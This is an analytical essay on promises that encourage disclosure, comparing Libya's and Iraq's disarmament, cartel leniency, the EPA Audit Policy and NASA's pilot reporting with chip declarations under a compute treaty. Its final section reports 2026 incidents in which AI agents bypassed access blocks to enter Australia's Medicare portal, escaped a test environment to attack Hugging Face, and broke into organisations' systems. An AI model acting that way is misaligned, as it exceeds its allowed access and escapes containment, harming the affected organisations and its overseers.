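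Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides historians of the invasion into two schools. One holds that the Bush administration invaded mainly because it feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists. If so, a complete and well-documented confession might have removed much of the case for war. The other school holds that the administration wanted to preserve and extend American dominance, in which case a confession would have changed little.

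Pauly thinks that by 2002 nothing Saddam did could have prevented the invasion. A full confession in 1991 would have had a better chance of working, though probably not a good one, since President George H. W. Bush said in May of that year that he did not want to lift sanctions while Saddam was in power.

### Libya in 2003

Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, had wanted a nuclear bomb since 1970. By 2003 his government had bought centrifuges, uranium and a warhead design from the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist. Shortly before the invasion of Iraq, Qaddafi's son Seif al-Islam told British intelligence that Libya wanted to discuss its weapons, and secret talks with Britain and the United States began.

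Qaddafi feared that a confession would become evidence against him. "They will laugh at us and document that we have WMD," he told his foreign minister. Libya asked for a non-aggression pact, but the two governments replied that it had to give up its weapons first.

American and British intelligence had penetrated Khan's network by then. In October 2003 they diverted a ship bound for Libya, the *BBC China*, to an Italian port and removed five containers of centrifuge parts. John Bolton, a State Department official who didn't know about the talks, wanted to announce the seizure at a press conference. The head of the CIA stopped him, and intelligence officers privately took the evidence to Libya.

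| What Libya learned in 2003 | What Libya did next |
|---|---|
| Before October: the Americans claimed to have evidence but gave no details | Denied having a weapons programme |
| 7 October: they had seized the centrifuge parts | Admitted inspectors, but said its nuclear work was for electricity |
| 20 November: they had recorded Khan discussing enrichment with the head of Libya's programme | Admitted wanting a bomb and handed over the warhead designs |

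On 13 December American troops captured Saddam, and Qaddafi hesitated again. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, phoned him to promise that Britain and the United States would respond well if Libya was open about its weapons. Two days later, Libya announced that it would give them up.

Seif al-Islam later said that the discreet handling of the seizure had convinced his father that the two governments were sincere. But the evidence was also a threat. According to a Libyan record of the November meeting, the CIA's Stephen Kappes remarked that in other circumstances Secretary of State Colin Powell might have presented the evidence to the UN. Once Libya knew what the CIA had, silence became more dangerous and a confession would reveal less that was new. We can't tell from the order of events whether trust or fear mattered more, and Seif al-Islam had an obvious reason to credit trust.

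Shared evidence does not reassure a target by itself. Iraq, like Libya, knew that inspectors had learned its secrets, in its case after Kamil's defection, but it got no relief when it confessed. Libya confessed to governments that had already told it they would accept a deal that left Qaddafi in power. Sharing evidence can also expose its source. Before the seizure, the CIA warned its informant in Khan's network that Khan would probably suspect a mole.

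### Libya after 2011

Britain and the United States kept their side of the bargain at first. By mid-2006 the United States had lifted most of its sanctions and restored full diplomatic relations with Libya. In June that year Britain and Libya signed a letter in which each promised not to threaten or use force against the other. The United States never gave a formal written assurance.

In 2011, Qaddafi tried to crush a rebellion. The UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and NATO's bombing helped the rebels overthrow Qaddafi, whom they killed that October.

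According to several participants' memoirs, President Obama's senior advisers never discussed the 2003 bargain when they debated whether to intervene. A few junior staff warned that an attack might convince countries like Iran that they needed nuclear weapons, but the discussion turned to other matters. William Burns, who had negotiated with Libya, later wrote that Qaddafi had kept his part of the deal on terrorism and nuclear weapons.

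Pauly counts the intervention as a broken assurance by both governments. That is hard to dispute for Britain, which had signed the letter. The American case is less clear, because nobody attacked Libya over anything it had disclosed, and the administration was trying to prevent a massacre. Keeping the nuclear programme might not have saved Qaddafi either, since Libya might never have built a bomb. But a government deciding whether to disarm will probably give more weight to how Qaddafi died than to whether a narrow reading of the promise allowed the intervention.

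North Korea's foreign ministry said in March 2011 that the West had disarmed Libya in order to invade it. In 2018, when US national security adviser John Bolton proposed Libya as a model for North Korean disarmament, North Korea threatened to cancel a summit with President Trump. But North Korea had already tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, so the 2011 intervention in Libya can't explain why it built them. Iran still agreed to its nuclear deal in 2015. The intervention seems to have helped people who already opposed disarmament, without making later promises worthless.

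The old promise got very little attention, which is the most worrying detail for a compute agreement. A later government might similarly break an assurance about chip declarations because nobody mentions it during a crisis over something else.

### Smuggled chips

An honest Chinese register would contain much evidence that people had broken American export rules. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total computing power. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000.

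Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If Malaysia joined a compute agreement, its disclosures could therefore be embarrassing too.

China might be tempted to do what Iraq did and declare only the chips that American investigators already knew about. On Epoch AI's central estimates, that would leave about 360,000 H100-equivalents undeclared. Ten thousand of them, networked together, could in principle take a little over a day to perform 10^24 operations, the threshold at which the MIRI draft treaty begins to ban training.

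American prosecutors have already brought large cases. In March 2026 they charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI technology to China. One of them, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October (The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The co-founder has not pleaded guilty, and the third man is a fugitive. Separately, federal authorities arrested a California company owner whom they accuse of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers (Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*).

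The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* describes how the Super Micro defendants allegedly deceived American inspectors. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers and used a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers. Inspectors under a compute agreement would therefore have to examine the chips themselves.

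Serial numbers in a truthful register would help investigators trace chips back through distributors to the people who sold them. A promise not to sanction China would not reassure brokers, because they could still be prosecuted. The main export-control charge in the Super Micro case carries up to 20 years in prison. Brokers would therefore have a strong reason to keep their chips off the register, even if Beijing wanted to declare them.

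The United States could try what worked in Libya and privately show Chinese officials its evidence before asking for a declaration. This would help most with the chips that investigators had already traced. But they couldn't use a statistical estimate that several hundred thousand more exist to find out who has them, so declaring those chips would still reveal a lot. Showing the evidence might also expose informants.

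### Locations and trade secrets

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect most existing chips to enter an agreement through declarations. They report that, of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, researchers using public sources have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them but have located only 15 per cent. The search for locations covered only large sites, and intelligence agencies presumably know more.

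Owners risk the most by declaring the sites that inspectors are least able to find for themselves. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, so an owner gives away little by declaring the address of a site that size. Declaring a smaller site may reveal something nobody else knew.

Records of what the chips are doing can be more sensitive than records of where they are. A competitor could copy methods from the training code that the MIRI draft requires developers to hand over, and the training data might prove that a developer broke copyright law. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate sites.

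Inspectors can also pass on what they see. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Under the MIRI draft, everything the technical body collects would go to the American and Chinese governments, which would do little to reassure anyone worried about spying by either one.

### The threat of sabotage

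A rival can use a list of data centres to choose targets for attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that states will sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating others through AI. They expect the sabotage to begin with spying and cyberattacks on training runs, and think it could end with physical attacks on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and want governments to preserve it.

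In the past, declaring a nuclear site has not protected it from attack. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 although it was under IAEA safeguards, and Saddam Hussein responded by hiding his nuclear work. In June 2025, the United States bombed Iranian sites that had also been under IAEA inspection.

Disclosure could, however, make sabotage less likely. A government that can check that a rival's data centre isn't being used for banned training has less reason to attack it, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang favour more transparency between states partly for this reason. But this works only if the government is worried about banned training. If it wants to stay ahead of its rival, the disclosed addresses help it choose what to attack.

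### When disclosure pays

The earlier rule for compliance also shows when a participant should disclose, once the harm from exposure is added to it. Here p is the chance of punishment if the participant stays silent, and q is the chance if it discloses. B is what the participant gives up by disclosing, such as free use of hidden chips, and L is still the loss from punishment. E is the extra harm from what others learn even if nobody breaks a promise, such as a competitor copying the participant's methods.

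Staying silent has an expected cost of pL. Disclosing costs B + E + qL. Disclosure is the better choice when

B + E + qL < pL,

which gives

q < p − (B + E)/L.

Suppose, for illustration, that L = 100, B = 10, E = 5 and p = 0.3. The participant should disclose only if q is below 0.3 − 0.15, or 15 per cent. If better detection raises p to 0.4, the threshold rises to 25 per cent.

| p | B | E | The participant discloses if q is below |
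|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 5 | 15% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 5 | 25% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 2 | 28% |
| 0.3 | 10 | 20 | 0% |

The third row resembles what happened in Libya, where the other side showed how much it already knew. That made silence riskier and left less for disclosure to reveal. In the last row, exposure would do so much harm that disclosure wouldn't be worthwhile even if the promise were perfectly reliable. A small data centre with valuable secrets and a hostile neighbour could be in that position.

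The rule leaves out partial confession, which is what Iraq chose. Suppose the participant in the first row declares only the chips others already know about. It gives up 4 instead of 10, reveals nothing new, and faces a 20 per cent chance of punishment for the rest. Its expected loss is 24, compared with 30 for silence. Full disclosure has an expected loss of 15 + 100q, so it is better than partial confession only if q is below 9 per cent. A promise that makes full disclosure better than silence may therefore still produce an incomplete register.

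An agreement can make partial confession less attractive by protecting only complete declarations. If this and better searches raised the chance of punishment for an incomplete declaration from 20 to 30 per cent, its cost would rise to 34, and full disclosure would be better at any q below 19 per cent. (Inspectors would also have to avoid mistaking an honest error for a deliberate omission.)

### Declaring chips without revealing everything

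A participant can commit itself to a full declaration before anyone else reads it. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) proposed this for North Korea's nuclear sites in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*. A simple version for chips would work as follows:

1. The state writes an entry for each cluster, with its location, chips and serial numbers, and adds a long random number to each entry.
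2. It runs each entry through a hash function, a calculation that turns text into a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the text.
3. It gives the codes to the other parties and keeps the entries.
4. When it later opens an entry, the others repeat the calculation and check that the code matches.

The state can't change an entry after handing over its code. The random numbers stop the other parties from running likely addresses through the function until one produces the same code.

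The state can then open its entries in stages as the other side delivers what it promised. If it opens a fifth of them at a time and each fifth does equal harm, with E = 5 it has suffered a harm of only 1 when it first finds out whether the other side keeps its word. This works less well for smuggled chips, because a single batch of serial numbers may be enough to prove the offence. The state would also prefer to open its least embarrassing entries first, so the parties might need to choose the order at random. Once it has opened the last entry, it has nothing left to withhold if the other side cheats.

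Other methods could protect code and data. Koopmanschap and Barten point to a 2023 protocol by Yonadav Shavit for checking how a developer trained a model. The chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model during training. The developer later provides a record of the run, and inspectors repeat small parts of it to see whether the fingerprints match. If they do this on a computer that both sides trust, kept on the developer's premises, they can check that a run stayed within the limit without taking the code away. Inspectors could also measure a data centre's power use and network traffic from outside the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether such methods would work for every chip that lacks built-in security features.

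These methods would lower E but still reveal a good deal. The number of codes shows roughly how many clusters a state has, unless the state adds blank entries. Inspectors have to visit sites, and once they know an address, the state can't make it secret again. Checks on declared chips also can't show that there are no undeclared ones.

Disclosures about smuggled chips are the hardest to protect in this way. To find missing chips, somebody must compare the register with the manufacturers' sales records, and the comparison will show which sales broke the rules. A neutral body could protect individual brokers by making the comparison and publishing only a total. But a total of several hundred thousand smuggled chips might lead Congress to demand sanctions.

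## Evidence from programmes that reward self-reporting

Companies and pilots who discover they have broken a rule must decide whether to report it, much as a state with smuggled chips must. American agencies have promised them leniency for self-reporting for decades. There are far more cases from these programmes than from disarmament, so researchers can sometimes measure whether a promise changed what people did.

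Studies of these programmes have to separate two effects of leniency. It may persuade people to report violations they would have hidden, and it may change how many violations they commit. If reports double from 50 to 100 in a year, offenders may be reporting a larger share of their violations, or there may be twice as many violations. The agency can't tell which from the number of reports alone, because it sees only the violations that somebody reports or discovers.

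### Leniency for cartels

The US Justice Department's Antitrust Division prosecutes cartels, which are groups of competitors who secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. The Division has offered leniency since 1978, but Connor (2018) describes the early programme as "long ineffective". Prosecutors had wide discretion to refuse, so a company that confessed couldn't be sure of receiving leniency. In August 1993 the Division made leniency automatic for the first company to report a cartel before an investigation began, and extended it to employees who cooperated.

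The Department of Justice's *Criminal Enforcement* (2022) sets out the current promise, which depends on when the company comes forward.

| | Type A: before an investigation | Type B: later, or when Type A does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| What the Division may already know | Nothing, from any source | Something, but not enough to convict the applicant |
| The company | No criminal charges | No criminal charges |
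| Current employees who cooperate | No criminal charges | Protection only if the Division chooses |
| Extra test | None | The company must be first, and leniency must not be unfair to others |

Both types require the company to report promptly, confess fully and cooperate throughout. It must also try to repay its victims and improve its compliance programme. A company that forced others into the cartel, or clearly led it, is not eligible for either type.

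The applicant can disclose information in stages. It first asks for a "marker", which holds its place in line while its lawyers investigate. To get one, it must identify itself, the industry and the general nature of the offence. The Division issues a conditional leniency letter once the applicant has supplied enough information, and usually issues a final letter after it has finished prosecuting the other members.

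Leniency also makes staying silent riskier, because only one company can receive it. Suppose a cartel has four members, each of the other three has a 10 per cent chance of confessing this year, and prosecutors have a 10 per cent chance of finding the cartel on their own. A member that stays silent then has a 34 per cent chance of exposure, compared with 10 per cent if nobody could gain by confessing. In the earlier rule for disclosure, the programme both lowers q and raises p. Since July 2025 the Division has added to this pressure by offering individual whistleblowers 15 to 30 per cent of some criminal fines.

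The promise binds only the Antitrust Division. Foreign competition authorities can still fine the company, and its customers can sue it.

### Limiting what customers can claim

Customers who win an antitrust case in the United States normally receive three times their losses, and they can collect the whole sum from any one member of the cartel. If three companies each overcharged their customers by $30 million, any one of them could owe $270 million. A company that confessed to prosecutors would give those customers much of the evidence they need to prove their case.

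Congress reduced this risk in June 2004 with the Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act (ACPERA). A leniency recipient now owes only the actual losses from its own sales ($30 million in the example) if it helps the customers with their lawsuit. The Daily Journal's *US DOJ gives important new guidance for antitrust leniency* points out that a court decides whether it helped enough only when the civil case ends, so the company confesses before it knows whether its damages will be limited. The same act raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to ten. ACPERA was originally temporary, but Congress made it permanent in 2020.

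The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the act in *Criminal Cartel Enforcement* (2011). The number of successful applicants hardly changed between the six years before the act and the six years after, but nearly twice as many of them reported cartels that the Division did not know about. The longer prison sentences may have caused some of this improvement.

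### Evidence that fewer cartels formed

Applications rose sharply after 1993. Scott Hammond, a senior official in the Division, said in 2001 that they had increased more than tenfold. By the end of 2007, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Will Not Appeal Stolt-Nielsen Decision* (2007), applicants' cooperation had led to scores of convictions and nearly $4 billion in fines. These figures are good evidence that the promise brought companies forward, but they can't show whether fewer companies were fixing prices.

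Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, approached that question by using every cartel case the Division filed from 1985 to 2005 to track how the number of discoveries changed. The number rose around the introduction of the new programme and later fell below its original level.

A hypothetical example shows why the later fall matters. Suppose 20 cartels form each year, and each year prosecutors discover 10 per cent of existing cartels while another 10 per cent collapse on their own. The number of cartels settles at 100, and prosecutors discover 10 a year. Suppose leniency then doubles the discovery rate to 20 per cent.

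| | Cartels in existence | Discoveries per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before leniency | 100 | 10 |
| Just after leniency begins | 100 | 20 |
| Years later, if 20 still form each year | 67 | 13 |
| Years later, if only 10 form each year | 33 | 7 |

If leniency only improved detection, discoveries would fall from their peak but stay above 10. A fall below 10 suggests that fewer cartels are forming. Miller concludes that his results are consistent with both better detection and better deterrence.

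Discoveries could also fall because the surviving cartels had learned to hide, or because leniency cases left prosecutors little time to look for other cartels. Much of the theoretical work on leniency assumes that prosecutors don't run short of time in this way. The Division also changed its policy only once, for every company, so Miller had no group of American companies without the programme for comparison.

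Harrington (2012) contrasts Miller's result with a study by Steffen Brenner, who found no sign that the European Commission's 1996 programme had made collusion harder. Brenner's data end in 2003, so they provide little evidence about a major 2002 revision that gave the first company to confess a much firmer promise of immunity. The Commission's early offer may have been too uncertain to work, but two studies with different data can't establish that.

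The CPI Antitrust Chronicle (2019) published a debate about an apparent decline in applications. A decline is hard to interpret for the same reason as a rise. Companies may have formed fewer cartels, or they may have decided that confessing was no longer worthwhile.

Some lawyers suspect the second, and the Division has since made leniency harder to get. In April 2022 it added the duty to report promptly (Department of Justice, *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy*) and stopped presuming that employees of Type B applicants would be protected (Arnold & Porter, 2022). Hellings (2023), in *Disconnect Between DOJ Antitrust Division Prosecutors and Criminal Antitrust Bar*, writes that recent changes had shaken defence lawyers' trust in prosecutors and affected the advice they gave clients. But the Division did not apply its new rules to people who had already come forward, because it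 judges each application under the version of the policy in force when the applicant received its marker (Department of Justice, *Leniency Policy*).

### Stolt-Nielsen loses its leniency

Stolt-Nielsen ran tankers that carried chemicals and other liquids. In 1998 it agreed with two competitors, Odfjell and Jo Tankers, to share out customers. Stolt-Nielsen's general counsel, Paul O'Brien, raised concerns in early 2002, resigned, and sued the company. The *Wall Street Journal* reported his lawsuit on 22 November, and the same day the company's outside lawyer asked the Antitrust Division about leniency.

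On 15 January 2003 the Division signed a letter promising not to prosecute Stolt-Nielsen for anything it had done in the cartel before that date. The company said in the letter that it had taken "prompt and effective action" to end its part once it discovered the activity. Its evidence helped the Division convict both competitors, which paid $62 million in fines, and send three of their executives to prison.

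The Division suspended the deal that April. It now believed that Stolt-Nielsen had continued to collude until November 2002, eight months after O'Brien's warning. In June it secured the arrest of Richard Wingfield, the executive who had supplied the most damaging document. It withdrew the company's leniency in March 2004. The letter allowed the Division to decide "at any time" that the company had broken the agreement, and then use everything the company had handed over as evidence against it.

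Stolt-Nielsen persuaded a court to forbid prosecutors from indicting it, but the government appealed. Judge Ambro (2006) held in *Stolt-Nielsen, S.A. v. United States of America* that courts can enforce agreements not to prosecute but, outside narrow exceptions, only after prosecutors have brought charges. American courts have generally read such agreements as protection against conviction, not against standing trial. The company therefore could not use the letter as a defence until it was indicted in September 2006.

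In *United States of America v. Stolt-Nielsen S.A*, Judge Kauffman (2007) dismissed the charges after hearing the witnesses. He read any ambiguity in the letter against the Division, which had drafted it, and the letter did not say that all collusion had to have stopped by March 2002. He also found no credible evidence that Stolt-Nielsen had kept colluding. Company documents showed it competing hard for contracts that the cartel had previously allocated. Most of the witnesses against Stolt-Nielsen had received immunity or shorter sentences for their testimony. The Division had suspended the deal after speaking to just one employee of a competitor, and had never asked Wingfield for his side.

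Hammond gives the prosecutors' account in *Scott Hammond on Stolt-Nielsen*, an interview with Vascott. He says that by the time the Division withdrew leniency, six members of the conspiracy had described continuing collusion, and that Stolt-Nielsen had put one of the cartel's ringleaders in charge of its internal investigation. The judge's version deserves more weight, because he saw both sides cross-examine the witnesses. But Hammond's account makes it plausible that the prosecutors thought the company had lied. If so, they broke a promise while believing they were enforcing its conditions.

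The company got what the Division had promised after more than four and a half years and a criminal indictment. The Division did not appeal, and said that Stolt-Nielsen was the only company it had ever tried to remove from the programme. In November 2008 it published new model letters. Flack and Segura (2009) thought the case might have frightened away other companies, which seems likely, but this was their opinion and they gave no count.

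### The environmental Audit Policy

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) makes a narrower promise to companies that find and report their own violations. Under its Audit Policy, introduced in December 1995 and revised in April 2000, the EPA waives the part of a penalty that punishes the seriousness of the offence but still collects whatever the company saved by breaking the rules. If a factory saved $200,000 by delaying a repair and would also have faced a $500,000 punishment, it pays only the $200,000.

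The main conditions are as follows:

- The company finds the violation through an audit or a similar routine check. If it finds it some other way, the EPA waives only 75 per cent of the punishment.
- It reports within 21 days, before the government or anyone else would have uncovered the problem.
- It normally corrects the violation within 60 days and takes steps to prevent another.
- It has not had the same or a closely related violation at that site in the past three years.
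- The violation did not cause serious actual harm.

The EPA also promises not to recommend criminal charges against the company, although the Justice Department makes the final decision and individual managers can still face prosecution. The promise does not bind state regulators or citizens who sue polluters, though some states have passed their own laws giving immunity to companies that report themselves.

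*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) examines which facilities use the policy. Facilities were more likely to self-report if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, or if they had legal immunity for what they disclosed. Both results fit the rule for disclosure, because enforcement probably raised the facilities' estimate of p and immunity lowered q.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that facilities that disclosed violations went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also inspected them less, which the researchers considered justified. The study compared these facilities with similar ones that had not disclosed, which accounts for obvious differences such as size and industry but can't fully account for changes inside a company. For example, a factory that hires a conscientious new manager may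 report old violations and also pollute less, even if the leniency did nothing to reduce its pollution.

Their 2010 study, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found that companies with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through after promising to police themselves. Heavy regulatory surveillance made companies more likely to keep that promise, but explicitly threatening them with sanctions when they made it had the opposite effect.

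The violations that companies report also tend to be small. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, 2004) compared self-reported violations with those the EPA had found. The self-reported ones were more likely to involve paperwork than emissions. Under a compute agreement, owners might likewise promptly report a wrong serial number but not a warehouse of undeclared chips.

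### Reports from pilots

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same terrain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began to collect the reports instead. NASA staff read each report in the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), remove the names, and return a dated receipt to the sender.

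Pilots get two protections. Under federal regulations, the FAA may not use their reports in enforcement, except for those about accidents or crimes, which NASA passes on. And if the FAA learns of the violation some other way, for example from an air traffic controller, the pilot can produce the receipt. The FAA may still record a violation but will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence. To qualify, the pilot must have:

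1. sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it;
2. broken the rule inadvertently;
3. had no FAA violation in the previous five years;
4. not shown a lack of competence, caused an accident or committed a crime.

The waiver binds the FAA and not foreign regulators, prosecutors or anyone suing for damages.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports, so pilots evidently trust it. But NASA warns users not to use the reports to measure how often something happens. Pilots have most reason to file when they think a controller noticed their mistake, because they might need the receipt to avoid a penalty, so the reports probably overrepresent errors that somebody else saw. The reports have helped aviation authorities find confusing procedures and faulty equipment, but nobody has isolated the effect of the immunity itself on how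 often pilots break rules.

### Export-control violations

BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the chip controls, offers lower penalties to companies that report their own violations. Under its guidelines, as revised in September 2024, the starting point for a civil penalty depends on whether the company reported itself and how serious the case is. For one illegal sale worth $10 million, the starting points would be as follows.

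| | Company reported itself | Company did not |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | Up to $5 million | Up to $10 million |
| Egregious case | Up to $10 million | Up to $20 million |

BIS can then raise or lower the penalty. It closes many disclosures of minor violations with a warning or no action. To get the discount, the company must report before BIS or another American agency learns the same facts from someone else. Since 2023 BIS has also treated a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor.

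Commerce can't promise a company that it won't be prosecuted. The Justice Department's National Security Division had a policy under which a company that disclosed a violation, cooperated and fixed the problem could normally expect to avoid prosecution and a fine. But the company had to report to the Division, since a report made only to BIS didn't count. It could lose the benefit if senior managers concealed the violation or if the exported items were especially sensitive. In March 2026 the Justice Department replaced such separate policies with a single one covering all corporate crime except antitrust.

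A case from June 2025 shows how the promises apply to different parties. The investment firm White Deer bought a company called Unicat, then discovered that it had been selling industrial catalysts to Iran and other sanctioned countries. White Deer reported the sales, and prosecutors declined to charge it. They also agreed not to prosecute Unicat, which gave up about $3.3 million. The Treasury and Commerce departments still imposed civil penalties on Unicat, and its former chief executive pleaded guilty.

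The following month the chip-design company Cadence, which had not reported itself, agreed to pay about $140 million and plead guilty to selling its products to a Chinese military university. The two cases involved different goods, buyers and sums, so disclosure may not explain the difference in outcome. There seems to be no equivalent of Miller's study for export controls, where officials can count disclosures but not unreported illegal sales.

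### Whether leniency encourages violations

A company may be more willing to break the law now if it knows it can confess later. If it has a 20 per cent chance of a $100 million fine, its expected penalty is $20 million. If it could always confess in time and pay nothing, its expected penalty would be zero. This is the objection to any amnesty for smuggled chips, and economic theory alone doesn't settle whether it is right. Leniency reduces the penalty for whoever confesses, but it also gives each cartel member reason to worry that a partner will confess first.

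On balance, the evidence from cartels suggests that leniency reduces violations. Harrington reports that in laboratory experiments, leniency generally led participants to form fewer cartels. In some experiments, though, the cartels that did form charged higher prices, possibly because only the most determined groups survived or because members used the threat of reporting to make one another keep to the agreement. Together with Miller's results, these findings make it unlikely that leniency greatly increases the number of cartels, but they do not rule out that the remaining cartels do more damage.

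These findings come from programmes that exclude the people most likely to exploit them. The Antitrust Division excludes ringleaders, the EPA excludes repeat violations, and the FAA excludes pilots who break rules on purpose. The findings therefore don't show that an amnesty without such exclusions would be equally harmless.

### What carries over to compute

Cartel leniency is the closest parallel to an amnesty for smuggled chips, because cartels, like smuggling, are deliberate, secret and profitable. The ASRS covers honest mistakes, and companies use the Audit Policy largely for minor ones. The success of these two programmes is weak evidence of whether a government would admit to importing several hundred thousand chips that it knew were smuggled.

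Smuggling also involves sellers, brokers, shippers and buyers, any of whom could expose the others, so a promise not to punish the first one who confesses might make them race to do so. A government declaring its own chips has no such competitor, so it can wait unless it fears that one of its suppliers will report it.

In theory, a compute agreement could easily copy NASA's role. A neutral body could receive declarations, remove what identifies individuals, and pass on only what other parties need. The MIRI draft instead sends unfiltered reports to Washington and Beijing. Copying NASA would be harder in practice, because the FAA can usually do its job without knowing who sent a report, while the United States could not verify a Chinese register without knowing whose chips were in it.

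The court would be the hardest part of a leniency programme to reproduce in an agreement between states. Stolt-Nielsen could take its leniency letter to a judge who had power over the prosecutors and held the Antitrust Division to its wording. If the United States promised not to penalise China for the contents of its register and then imposed sanctions, China could complain to an international tribunal only if the United States had accepted its jurisdiction, and no tribunal could force the United States to lift the sanctions. China would probably have to retaliate instead. Even with a court, Stolt-Nielsen spent years under threat of prosecution, and a state cut off from chips for that long might fall permanently behind.

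The Antitrust Division also needs companies to keep confessing, so it has a reason to treat each one fairly. The US government might need only one large declaration from China, and would have less to lose by exploiting it. The Division does not compete with the companies it regulates and gains little from ruining an honest applicant, but American officials who want to preserve a lead in AI might welcome an excuse to cut off China's supply of chips.

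Companies and brokers under American jurisdiction are in a better position than states, because they can rely on the same courts as Stolt-Nielsen did. But a broker who worked across several countries would need promises from more than one government. If he confessed in Houston to win leniency, prosecutors in Singapore could still charge him over the same shipment.

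## What AI companies that report or hold back can be promised

An American AI company can ask a court to enforce a promise of leniency, as the shipping company Stolt-Nielsen did. But an AI company faces legal threats from more directions. Regulators may investigate what it reports, legislators may demand its records, foreign governments may prosecute it, and victims may sue. Investors in a publicly traded company can also sue if it exaggerated how safe its models were. A company that slows down also falls behind its rivals, and may break antitrust law if it asks them to slow down with it. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide to such arrangements by the law firm Holland & Knight, also lists risks involving trade secrets, export controls and directors' duties to shareholders.

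### What followed the disclosures of 2026

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was collecting Australian health data bypassed access blocks and entered a portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests.

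| Date in 2026 | Official response |
|---|---|
| Summer | The FTC opens an investigation of AI companies |
| 9 September | Senator Josh Hawley begins an inquiry into OpenAI |
| 30 September | The FTC confirms its investigation |
| 6 October | OpenAI and Anthropic appear before an Australian parliamentary committee |
| 14 October | Eight American states sue OpenAI |
| 15 October | News breaks that the FTC has sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic |
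| November | California sues OpenAI, and Australia announces new AI rules |

The FTC's investigation was probably not a punishment for the companies' disclosures. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency opened it in the summer, and Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported for Axios that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The disclosures may still have widened the investigation. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes demands for documents about security incidents, along with marketing materials and privacy policies.

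The eight state lawsuits mostly concern ChatGPT's effect on children and other vulnerable users. They accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about safety, and Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that they also cite the cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic had disclosed break-ins too, but these states sued only OpenAI, which suggests that the chatbot mattered more to them than the disclosures. Arkansas, a partial exception, also wants to restrict OpenAI's advanced testing and its work on self-improving models until the company adds safeguards (TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*). California's later suit accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could endanger the public (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)).

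No regulator or court appears to have fined either company over the disclosed incidents by early December. But OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day searching its records for other break-ins, and had notified over 100 organisations, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*. A company that didn't search would save that money and have less to report, so a promise that protects only reports gives companies little reason to search.

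### Penalties for the incident, the delay or the report

If a government penalises companies for incidents, they have a reason to prevent them, but also to hide any that happen. A penalty for late reporting gives companies a reason to report quickly. If the government penalises the report itself, or uses it to punish something it would never otherwise have discovered, companies have a reason to keep quiet.

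Australia's anger was largely about the delay. OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in in August but did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a low-level public inbox. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met Sam Altman about a week before that message arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said at first that an inquiry would examine criminal charges (Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*, 2026). On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the parliamentary committee (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

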